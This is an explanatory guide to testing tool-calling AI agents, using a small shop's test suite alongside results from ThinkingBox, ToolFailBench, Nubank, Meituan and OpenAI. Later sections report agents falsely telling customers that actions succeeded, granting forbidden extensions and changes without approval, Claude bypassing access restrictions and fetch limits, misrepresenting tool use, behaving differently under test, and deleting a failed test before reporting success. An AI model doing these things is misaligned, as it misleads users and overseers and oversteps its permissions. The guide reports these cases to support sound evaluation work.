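A robustness score can be 1.00 even when individual tasks give different results, because the formula compares totals. If two rows start to fail and two others start to pass, the score is still 1.00. Comparing the results row by row shows these changes, but some may be due to chance. A row that passes 90% of the time in any wording will give different results in 18% of pairs of runs, so the wording may not be the cause of a single failed paraphrase. The developer has to run each wording several times before attributing a failure to it.

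Accuracy drops much more when a rewording removes information. In *From Text to Voice*, another study from Dialpad, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) had two models make the requests in *CONFETTI* deliberately vague. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 37.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 75.9% to 61.0%. Because the expected calls stayed the same, an agent that reasonably asked for a missing detail would have failed, so poor understanding can't explain the whole drop.

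### Speaking instead of typing

Most of the Dialpad study is about customers who speak to an agent. Laskar and colleagues took 313 *CONFETTI* requests that need a tool call and turned each one into speech with six synthetic voices. The expected calls and the scoring stayed the same, so any difference should come from the audio. They gave the recordings directly to models that accept speech, and also tried transcribing the speech first and giving the model the text:

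| Model | Typed text | Direct speech | Transcribed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2% | 60.4% | 58.9% |

Losses of 1.8 to 4.8 points with direct speech look modest. Some of the loss may not even be the models' fault, since human listeners found that 2.3% of a sample of clean recordings didn't faithfully convey the original text. But the averages hide many changes to individual requests. The study counts the cases in which a model made exactly the right call for the typed request and failed on a recording of it:

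| Model | Drop in average score | Right when typed, wrong when spoken (of 1,878 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 2.6 points | 229 (12%) |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 4.8 points | 254 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.8 points | 329 (18%) |

Qwen3-Omni's average score drops the least, by 1.8 points, but it has the most broken requests. Other requests must have scored better when spoken, offsetting most of the losses. Random variation probably explains some of the changes in both directions, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 where the setting was available. Still, a developer who saw only the change in the average would badly underestimate how often speech changed the result.

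Wrong argument values were the most common kind of new failure, at 57% for Gemini, 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. In the shop, the agent could hear order 4415 as 4450. Between a quarter and a little over a third of the new failures were wrong decisions about whether to call a tool, which better speech recognition alone might not fix.

GPT-Realtime-1.5's score also depended on the voice. It scored 64.0% with one synthetic voice, the same as with typed text, and 54.0% with another. Background noise, such as café or traffic sounds, made little difference to Qwen3-Omni, the only model tested for it. Laskar and colleagues call their synthetic speech an optimistic stand-in for real calls, which have hesitations, interruptions and bad lines. If the shop added a phone service, its developer could convert the 20 rows to synthetic speech in an afternoon, then replace the recordings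 with real calls as they came in.

### Adding tools to the list

The tool list can grow after a test. The shop might add a tool for exchanges or connect the agent to another MCP server with dozens of tools.

*LongFuncEval* (2025) tested models on longer and longer tool lists, until the input reached about 65,000 and then 120,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At a typical 200 tokens per tool description, 120,000 tokens is roughly 600 tools. Nearly every model did worse with the longer lists. Mistral-large's performance dropped the most, by up to 94%, and it began to invent tool names. GPT-4o's performance dropped very little.

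The correct tool's position in the list also mattered. Granite 3.1 8B did worst when the correct tool was in the middle, while three other models tended to do better when it was near the end. These are all old models, so the size of the drops is weak evidence of how current ones would do. Sensitivity to position is still worth testing for, because a server can return the same tools in a different order.

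Performance can also change when the added tools are related to the correct one, according to 2025 work by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor cited in *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026). One tool called request_exchange might cause the shop's agent more trouble than 50 tools for booking flights. *AgentRobustBench* tests for this by having a language model invent tools that are related to an existing one but serve different purposes. *ToolRobustBench* also rewrites tool descriptions to remove phrases that match the request. For instance, the description of cancel_order could become "Stop a purchase before dispatch", and an agent that understands the tool should still pass row 11.

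Products with hundreds of tools often use a search step to shortlist tools for each request. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) studied how long that shortlist should be in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* They pooled 370 functions from BFCL and ranked them for each request by matching words. A list of 50 tools included the correct one for 90.8% of requests. A system that learned when to stop adding tools included it for 90.3%, with an average of about seven tools per list.

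Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose better from the shorter lists. It picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with lists of varying length and 87.1% when it always got five tools. When the right tool was on the list but not ranked first, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9%. These are some of the few 2026 results on list length for a capable model, and they suggest that even a handful of extra tools can lower accuracy.

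A search step can also fail by leaving the right tool off the shortlist. If the shortlist includes the right tool for 90% of requests and the model picks it 90% of the time when it's there, the agent gets 81% right. A test that gives the model a fixed list of six tools skips the search step, so its pass rate would be 90%. Repantis and colleagues recommend checking separately whether the list included the right tool, whether the model chose it, and whether the call succeeded.

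### Correcting for lucky guesses

Shorter lists are also easier to guess from, so two pass rates from lists of different lengths aren't quite comparable. If an agent would get a share g right by guessing, its corrected score is:

Corrected score = (pass rate − g) / (1 − g)

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with 0 for an agent that does no better than guessing. With N tools and one right answer, g is 1/N:

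| Tools on offer | Right by guessing | What 90% is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 17% | 88% |
| 50 | 2% | 89.8% |

Correcting for guessing can shrink an apparent improvement. Sonnet's 87.1% with five tools falls to 84% after the correction. If the varying lists had all contained two tools, its 93.1% would fall to 86%, and most of the six-point gain would have come from easier guessing.

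Random guessing is a low baseline, though. If 60% of the shop's call requests are about where an order is, an agent that always calls get_order_status picks the right tool 60% of the time. A score of 90% is 75% of the way from that agent's score to a perfect one. If the grader also checks the arguments, guessing hardly matters, because an agent is unlikely to guess an order number such as 4417.

Repantis and colleagues use a different correction for shortlists, called bits over random:

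BoR = log₂(observed success rate / success rate of random selection)

Each extra bit doubles the ratio of the system's success rate to that of random selection. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows why success rates need some correction for chance. Two search systems each found at least one relevant document for more than 99% of queries, but random selection would have done so too, because each query had hundreds of relevant documents and the systems returned 100 at a time. The shop would have the same problem if it shortlisted five of its six tools. A random shortlist would include the right tool 83% of the time, so a 90% success rate would be worth only 0.11 bits.

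BoR is less suitable for judging whether an agent is reliable. In one comparison, search systems with success rates of 85.7% and 98.7% differed by only 0.2 bits in BoR, although the first missed eleven times as many answers. A customer would care about those misses, and the simpler correction keeps the difference visible.

### Three changes to the shop's suite

The developer can start by running every row five times, which takes 100 model requests. But if a row fails 10% of the time, five trials have only a 41% chance of showing a failure, compared with 90% for 22 trials. The extra trials should go to the seven rows that change something and the five no-call rows, where a rare mistake could cancel an order. With 22 trials for each of those 12 rows and five for each of the eight lookups, a full run takes 304 requests. The developer can then list which rows passed every time, sometimes or never,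 and investigate those that passed sometimes, which the original single run counted as either passes or failures.

*Key Findings* also recommends repeating tests at regular intervals, which can reveal the effects of a model update.

Each important request should have a few wordings, preferably copied from customers' messages. A request passes only if all its wordings pass, which also keeps the developer from counting five wordings of one request as five independent test cases.

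Finally, the test should load its tools from the same place as the live agent, in the same order and through the same search step if there is one. When the tool list changes, the developer has to check the expected calls as well as rerun the suite. Suppose the shop adds a tool that finds a customer's recent orders. Asking "Which order?" was the right response to row 18, but a good agent would now look up the orders first, and it would fail the test unless the developer had updated that row.

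## Does choosing the right tool mean the task gets done?

The shop's agent passes row 9 by requesting a refund for the broken order, because the suite stops at that call. The customer gets the money only if the refund also goes through, and the agent has to notice if it doesn't.

Here are five ways a task can fail, most of which can happen even after a perfect first call. The last two columns compare the shop's rows with a state check, which lets the agent finish the task on a practice database and then compares the records with the expected ones.

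| What goes wrong | In the shop | Row that stops at the first call | State check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, wrong order | The agent looks up 4471 instead of 4417 | Detects it, if the grader compares arguments | Misses it, because a lookup changes no records |
| Unnoticed failure | The payment service rejects the refund, and the agent writes "Your refund is on its way" | Misses it | Detects the missing refund, but not the false message |
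| Ignored result | The help page gives 14 days for returns, and the agent says 30 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Missing second step | The customer wants 4425 cancelled if it hasn't shipped. The agent checks the status and stops | Misses it | Detects it |
| Extra change | The customer gives a new address for 4440, and the agent also changes 4433 | Detects it only if both calls are in the first response | Detects it |

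A row with a mocked result can catch most of what the shop's rows miss. For the refund, the mock would return an error and the grader would check that the agent reports it in its reply. This only works for problems the developer has thought of, and developers are unlikely to write a row to catch an agent that changes the address on the wrong order as well as the right one.

### Six steps at 95% each

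Suppose a customer writes "Cancel 4425, 4438 and 4440 if they haven't shipped", and the agent looks up each order before cancelling it. That takes six calls. If the agent gets each call right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of six correct calls is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

To get all six calls right 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each one right 99.1% of the time. A developer would need about 300 test rows without a failure to support that claim.

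Real errors aren't independent, though. If the agent misunderstands "if they haven't shipped", it may get all six calls wrong for the same customer. With a 5% error rate per call, the agent could complete anywhere from 70% of requests, if no request has more than one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall on the same requests. The usual calculation gives a figure near the bottom of this range, so it's often too pessimistic.

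Agents can also repair errors. In one task from *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025), an agent must create files in a folder that doesn't exist. It passes whether it creates the folder first or tries to write the files, reads the error message and then creates the folder. If the shop's agent noticed and fixed half of its errors, its effective success rate per step would be 97.5% and it would complete 86% of six-step requests. Some errors can't be repaired, such as cancelling an order that the customer wanted.

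*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) scores single tool calls and whole conversations on the same tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants to book flights, hotels, restaurants and so on. Claude Opus 4.6 made 95% of the expected tool calls and supplied 88% of the expected arguments. But it passed all three trials on only 34% of the conversations, and at least one trial on 51%.

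A conversation passes only if it contains every expected call, argument and tool output, so an agent that satisfied the customer in some other way would fail. But the rule ignores extra calls, so an agent that also made an unwanted booking could pass. The 34% is therefore a rough guide to how many customers would get what they asked for.

The same figures show that failures cluster in conversations that are much harder for the model than others. Its average pass rate can't be higher than 51%, so if every conversation were equally hard, it would pass three trials in a row at most 13% of the time, well short of the actual 34%.

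### ThinkingBox: checking the records

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a traveller asking a support agent to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent finds the reservation and says it has added the request, but the booking's special_requests field is still empty. ThinkingBox, which Microsoft released in August 2026, is a test environment that checks the records an agent leaves behind. Its benchmark has 507 business tasks in five areas: online retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm.

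A trial goes like this:

1. The software starts a fresh set of tools and fills their databases with the task's initial records.
2. The agent receives the company's policy and the customer's opening message, which often leaves out something it needs.
3. The agent calls tools and asks questions. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer and reveals further facts only when asked.
4. When the conversation ends, the software compares the whole database with the expected one.
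5. The software shuts everything down, so nothing carries over to the next trial.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, write the rule for passing as a product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each c is 1 if a check succeeds and 0 if it fails, so one wrong record fails the whole trial. The agent can reach the right records in any way. For 30 tasks, a judge model also answers a yes-or-no question about the reply, such as whether the agent said that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

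Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task, or 10,140 trials per model. Here are five of the models, with the tasks sorted by how often each model passed them:

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
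| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5%, but it passed only 241 of the 507 tasks every time, for a pass^20 of 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.4%, but it passed only 38 tasks every time, or 7.5%. The 10.9% figure for its pass^20 is too high because it comes from raising each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power, which overestimates pass^k.

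Claude Opus 5 and Qwen need different kinds of work. About 62% of Claude's failed trials were on tasks it never passed, compared with 22% of Qwen's. Claude never passed 106 tasks, but Kimi-K3 passed at least 75 of them at least once, so the tasks themselves can't explain most of Claude's repeated failures.

The number of steps affects pass rates less than the simple calculation predicts. Retail tasks need 4.4 actions on average and insurance tasks need 4.7, but the average pass rate over 14 models was 59% for retail and 33% for insurance. Hotel bookings need 8.8 actions and had a pass rate of 40%, higher than insurance.

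Claude Opus 5 made an average of 10.4 tool calls per trial, of which 1.7 returned an error. If errors were independent and any one of them ruined the task, it would have passed about 16% of trials. It actually passed 66.5%, so it repaired many errors, the errors were concentrated in certain trials, or both. The published averages don't show which.

### Most failed trials looked finished

The ThinkingBox team sorted the failed trials into four categories. These are averages over 14 models, with an example of each from the paper:

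| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | An employee wants write access to a system. The tool returns an error because he already has read access, and the agent tells him it has updated his access |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | A customer has already had two payment extensions, the maximum. The agent looks this up and grants a third |
| Incomplete resolution | 7.0% | The agent marks a ticket about a missing parcel as solved, and its last message is "In the meantime?" |
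| No state-changing action | 2.9% | The agent finds a customer's ticket but doesn't put it on hold, as company policy requires |

The "tool usage" category covers trials in which the agent didn't recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. It doesn't refer to choosing the wrong tool. In all four examples, the agent's first call was a sensible lookup, so a test that checked only the first call and accepted sensible lookups would have passed all four.

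The paper's abstract says that many failed trials end cleanly after valid state-changing actions. That seems to contradict a table in which four out of five failures involve tool errors. The appendix looks at 79,853 failed trials by 12 models and adds one condition at a time:

| What the failed trial looked like | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a completion message and no question | 84.9% |
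| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

Both claims can be true because the failure categories have a fixed order, starting with tool usage. If an agent fails to recover from a bad lookup and later changes the wrong record, the trial counts as a tool-usage failure, even if its last call succeeded. If the two tables covered the same trials, at least 47% of the failures would have both an unrecovered tool problem and an apparently clean finish. The real figure may differ a little because the tables cover different sets of models.

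The word "valid" in the paper's abstract is still slightly too strong. The 80.9% figure counts any call to a tool that changes records, including calls that returned an error, as in the example of the employee's access. The 67.2% figure excludes errors only in the last result.

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a follow-up from November 2026, reports that about two in three failed runs looked complete. In 99% of failures, the final database differed from the expected one. The agent made a change nobody asked for in 43% of failures and left out a required change in 25%.

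The two-in-three figure doesn't measure the share of failures that a suite like the shop's would miss, because none of the signals behind it compares the agent's calls with expected calls. Li and colleagues describe those signals as intentionally weak. A row with the right history and a mocked result could have caught the third payment extension, because the correct next step was to refuse it. ThinkingBox still shows that a polite closing message and a successful last call are poor evidence that the agent did the job.

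In another example from the follow-up, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking to a different type of room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller it was done.

Microsoft then trained Qwen on separate tasks, using the state check as the reward. The trained model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. Across the benchmark, the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107, while the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. Many of the original model's failures were therefore on tasks it could already solve, but not reliably.

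A ThinkingBox failure can be minor. The trained model failed one of its 20 hotel attempts because of a missing tag that the traveller might never have noticed. Each task also has only one acceptable final state. The simulated customers make mistakes too. An audit flagged 6.3% of their follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

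### Getting the right answer and not using it

If a help page gives 14 days for returns and the agent tells the customer 30, the answer is wrong but the database is still correct. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests for this kind of error with 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool in 750 of the tasks and should answer directly in the other 250.

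The test separates the decision to call a tool from the use of the result:

1. The model receives a question and a set of tools, and either makes a call or answers.
2. If it makes a call, the software returns a mocked result that contradicts the value the model would probably remember.
3. The model writes its final answer and can't make any more calls.

A set of fixed rules and two judge models then vote on what happened. A model passes a tool task if it calls the expected tool and uses the result. Here are five of the 19 models:

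| Model | Used the result properly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Invented extra data | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

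For 18 of the 19 models, making no valid call was more common than all the failures after a call combined. This favors the shop's kind of test, which can detect a missing call. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which made a call on 79% of the tool tasks, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test that checked only whether the model made a call would show a gap of just 5 points between them. The gap is 32 points when only the tasks on which they used the result properly are counted.

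How often models ignore a result also depends on the subject. Soni's poster for *ToolFailBench* reports a median rate of 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, excluding the two Llama models. The finance tasks involve data such as share prices, where a remembered figure can look plausible. These rates come from the fixed rules alone, which can count a faithful paraphrase as an ignored result, so the finance figure may be somewhat too high.

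Row 6, about the returns period, can use the same trick, much as Grafana's tests use a random team name. If the mocked help page gives the period as 17 days, an agent that answers "30 days" hasn't used the page, but it would still pass the original row.

None of ToolFailBench's tools fail, and each task needs only one step. Most models make about ten tool calls in a ThinkingBox trial, which gives them many more chances to mishandle a result, so the two benchmarks' results don't conflict.

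When a tool fails, an honest agent and a dishonest one can get the same score. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks, including BFCL, for counting both a made-up answer and a truthful report of the failure as incorrect. The shop's state check would have the same problem. If the payment service is down, the database contains no refund whether the agent writes "Your refund is on its way" or "The refund didn't go through, so I've told a colleague", though the second reply is much better for the customer.

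The developer therefore has to grade the reply as well, preferably against known facts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two model judges agreed only moderately when classifying how agents behaved after a failure (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58), but much more closely on whether the answer matched the truth (0.91). For the shop, "Does the agent say that the refund succeeded?" is a better question for a judge than "Did the agent handle the failure well?"

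### Why keep testing single calls?

Cost is the most obvious reason. On ThinkingBox's retail tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 11.3 model requests per trial, each with about 25,000 tokens of input and output. Each of the shop's rows takes one short request. Microsoft's estimate of $0.475 per successful attempt implies a cost of about $0.32 per trial with Claude Opus 5 and about $3,200 for all 10,140 trials, not counting the simulated customer. A small suite would cost far less, but the developer would still wait for whole conversations to finish after every edit to a tool description.

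State checks also need an environment that the developer can reset before every trial. The shop would need a practice copy of its order system, with payments and deliveries that behave like the real ones, and an expected final state for every task. The expected call for a tool-choice test, such as "request_refund, order_id 4431", takes only a few seconds to write.

The final records don't show how the agent reached them, either. An agent that looked up a stranger's order before finding the right one would still leave the database correct, as would one that wasted many calls. *Willful Disobedience*, a paper from Microsoft Research, points out that tests of outcomes alone can miss unsafe tool use and broken rules, and presents a tool that looks for such failures in transcripts. In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, armincat (2026) describes an agent at the company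 Funnel that kept rerunning a query because the tool showed only the first 20 rows of the result. Every call succeeded. A simple limit on repeated calls would have stopped the agent.

In 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the grader doesn't check the agent's reply, so an agent could make the right change, tell the customer something false and still pass.

The best argument for single-call tests is that they show where a failure began. When row 11 fails, the developer has only one message and one wrong call to check. A failed ThinkingBox trial averages 27 messages for Claude Opus 5 and 45 for GLM-5.1, and the first mistake may come long before the wrong record. In *AgentRx*, another Microsoft project, people annotated 115 failed runs by hand because such failures are hard to locate.

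*Before the Fall*, which has a suite of 120 tasks including refunds and orders, narrows down where a failed run went wrong. It replays the run from different points and compares the chance of failure from each point with the chance from the start. If the agent usually succeeds from the start but nearly always fails after its third call, the problem probably began by that call. If it nearly always fails from the start too, the agent may not be able to do the task.

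The shop's developer can use both kinds of test, running the 20 rows after every change and a few complete tasks on the practice database before each release, including one in which the payment service is down. When a complete task fails, the developer finds the first wrong call in the transcript and saves everything before it as the start of a new row, which, like row 14, starts partway through a conversation. If the agent changed the address on 4433 after correctly changing 4440, the new row would contain everything up to and including the successful change to 4440 and expect no further call.

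## Does a pass rate predict behaviour with real users?

A quarter of the shop's rows need no tool call, simply because the developer wrote five of them. Customers may send a different mix. Suppose 40% of their messages need no call, since people say thanks, forget their order numbers and ask for things the shop doesn't do. The agent passed all 15 call rows and 3 of the 5 no-call rows, so with that mix it would get this share of messages right:

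0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%

More generally, if wᵢ is the share of real messages that are of kind i, and pᵢ is the pass rate on that kind, then:

Weighted pass rate = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

If only one message in fifty needed no call, the same test results would give 99%. The developer can find the real mix by sorting a few hundred logged messages.

Weighting doesn't reduce sampling error. With only five no-call rows, the true pass rate for that group could be anywhere from 23% to 88%. Even if the agent never failed a request that needs a tool call, the true overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 69% to 95%, compared with the weighted estimate of 84%.

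### Some mistakes cost more than others

Suppose a wrong lookup costs the shop £0.10 and a wrong refund or cancellation costs £30. Here are two invented agents, each handling 1,000 messages:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lookups | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong refunds or cancellations | 0 | 20 |
| Success rate | 90% | 98% |
| Cost of mistakes | £10 | £600 |

The prices are guesses, but Agent B is the worse choice as long as a wrong refund costs more than five times as much as a wrong lookup.

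### Tuning the agent to the table

Google's *ADK Evaluation Guide* recommends starting with one or two test cases, fixing whatever fails, and rerunning until they pass, and says to expect five to ten attempts or more. That's a reasonable way to debug an agent, but it makes the final score weak evidence of how the agent will handle any other request.

Chance alone can produce a large improvement. Suppose the developer tries ten new prompts that make no real difference, and every row has an 85% chance of passing in any trial. The best of the ten scores will average about 96%, and there is a one-in-three chance that at least one prompt gets 20 out of 20. If the developer keeps the winning prompt and runs the table again, the expected score is 85%.

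The guide also lists ways to raise a low tool-call score without changing the agent. The developer can update the expected calls, or switch from EXACT matching to IN_ORDER or ANY_ORDER, which allow extra calls.

Sometimes the test is wrong, as when row 11 fails a careful agent for checking the order's status first. But if the developer adds a help search to the expected calls for "What is the capital of France?", row 20 will pass without the agent getting any better. Switching the whole suite to ANY_ORDER would make every no-call row pass, also without improving the agent.

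As with new rows, a colleague can label the request without seeing the agent's answer. If they choose the new call, the old row was probably wrong. The developer should then rescore the previous version of the agent under the corrected rule. Otherwise, the change in the pass rate will include the effect of the easier test as well as any improvement in the agent.

Held-out rows give a fairer estimate. The developer sets them aside and runs them only after tuning is finished. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for the judge models that assess Xiaotuan, an assistant for food delivery and other local services from the Chinese company Meituan. They take about 1,000 logged examples for each quality they want to judge, refine the judge's prompt on half of them, then freeze the prompt and report the judge's accuracy on the other half. They also keep each conversation in one half,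 because otherwise a customer's second message could be in the held-out set while the nearly identical first message was in the tuning set.

Held-out rows become less reliable as a test the more they are used. Once the developer reads a failure and edits a tool description to fix it, that row belongs with the tuning rows. Choosing the best of ten prompts by their held-out scores also causes a problem, even if nobody looks at the rows, because the winning prompt may again owe part of its score to luck.

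### How a table goes out of date

A new model can break an agent whose prompt hasn't changed. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Nubank, a financial company. Nubank's card-delivery agent ran on GPT-4.1, which looked up the customer's details before replying although the prompt didn't explicitly require it. GPT-5 followed the prompt more literally and skipped the lookups. Nubank fixed the problem by adding an instruction to call the tools first whenever a reply needs customer data, and the GPT-5 version then did better on nearly all of its tests. A pass rate measured on GPT-4.1 would not have predicted how the first GPT-5 version behaved. Nubank now runs its full test suite before it changes models.

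The expected calls also go out of date. Adding a tool can change the right response to a request. For example, the order-finding tool would make "Which order?" the wrong answer to row 18. Meituan's merchants, prices and rules change constantly, so Chen and colleagues draw their examples from the latest six months of logs and replace old ones with newly found failures. The drawback is that scores from different months come from different examples. A small team could keep its original rows as a regression suite and refresh only the rows it uses to estimate reliability.

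Public benchmarks also risk contamination, where a model has seen the test during training. BFCL's requests and answer keys are online, so a model trained on web text may have learned some of them, and its score could partly reflect memory. Testing the model on newly written rows of the same difficulty would help expose this. The shop's private table is much safer, as long as it stays out of public code repositories. Deliberate gaming is a separate problem, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

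### Actions nobody thought to forbid

A table can test only for behaviour that its author imagined. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude's developers hadn't intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An intent-to-tool test could miss the use of shortened links, because the agent would pass if the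 row expected a call to the fetch tool and the grader checked only the tool's name.

The shop's agent could do something similar with its six tools. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a parcel that has already shipped, and cancel_order returns an error. The agent might call update_address to redirect the parcel to the shop's own warehouse, which gets the customer roughly what they wanted. No row tests for this, and the developer could write a hundred more rows without thinking of it. It's safer to code update_address to reject any order that has shipped, whatever the agent's reason for calling it.

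### Do test scores predict results in deployment?

A limited search found no studies that compare tool-choice scores with success in deployment. Several recent studies make similar comparisons using other kinds of score.

Gupta and colleagues compared 11 versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. Judge models scored each version's conversations for failures, such as not checking the delivery data. Nubank then put the versions live and asked customers, right after a support conversation, how likely they were to recommend the service. The two versions whose failure rates fell most, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in customer ratings, of up to 37 points. Ratings rose very little for a version that had barely improved in testing.

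This is encouraging, but the shop is trying to predict something harder. Nubank's first version could only search help pages and pass customers to staff, while later ones could also track and reissue cards. An upgrade that large should improve almost any measure. Nubank also used the test scores to reject weak versions before release, so nobody knows how those would have done with customers. The judges also made mistakes. On the delivery-data check, the judge agreed with experts' labels 73% of the time, while always giving the more common label would have matched them 57% of the time.

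The relationship also differs between agents. Nubank's debt agent reduced judged failures by 3.5 points, and its customer rating rose by 40. Its credit-limit agent reduced two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points, and its rating rose by 4.5. Each agent had its own tests, which probably explains some of the difference, but the shop still can't use Nubank's results to estimate how much a better pass rate would improve its customer ratings.

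Meituan's evidence covers just one pair of versions. Chen and colleagues replayed logged requests and found that the new version scored higher, with the biggest gain in how it used its tools. In a 14-day live trial with nearly two million users per version, users of the new version placed 6.1% more paid orders (95% interval 2.9% to 8.7%). The test and the trial both favoured the new version, but a single match could be luck. Better tool choice may also not be the reason for the extra orders, since the new version gave more relevant and accurate recommendations too.

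The most careful forecasts come from OpenAI, and they concern misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or writing disallowed sexual content. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method with these steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with personal details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
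3. Count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and freeze those rates as forecasts.
4. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which resembles a table built from past failures. In 13 cases where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 7 times, about as often as a coin toss would, while the random sample did so 12 times. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15.

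But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, mostly because many rates of misbehaviour hardly moved. It was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Of the behaviours they describe, this is probably the closest to a tool-choice error, so the result is a bad sign for forecasting tool choice.

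They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. This suggests that realistic mocks may matter as much to the shop as realistic requests.

An agent's success rate can also differ between real people and simulated customers. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in retail tasks from τ-bench. Agents succeeded less often with simulated customers than with these participants on hard tasks, and more often on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points, which is larger than many differences between agents.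 The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

An agent may behave differently because it recognises a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real situations, where the agent had to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. An artificial test can therefore underestimate an agent as well as overestimate it. A test message such as "Where is my order 4417?" is unlikely to have any such effect, since it looks just like a real one.

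### Turning live conversations into rows

A developer can measure how the agent does with customers directly by reading a random sample of its conversations. If 10 out of 200 contain a wrong action, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. The same sample also shows the mix of requests, which the developer can use to weight the table.

Reviewing 200 conversations would also take 36 hours at 10.8 minutes each, the pace of the experts who reviewed benchmark tasks for *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. A random sample will also contain few cancellations, where mistakes do the most harm. The developer could read every cancellation and a small sample of everything else, then weight the two groups by their real share of messages.

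Reading real conversations turns up faults that a table would miss. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted.

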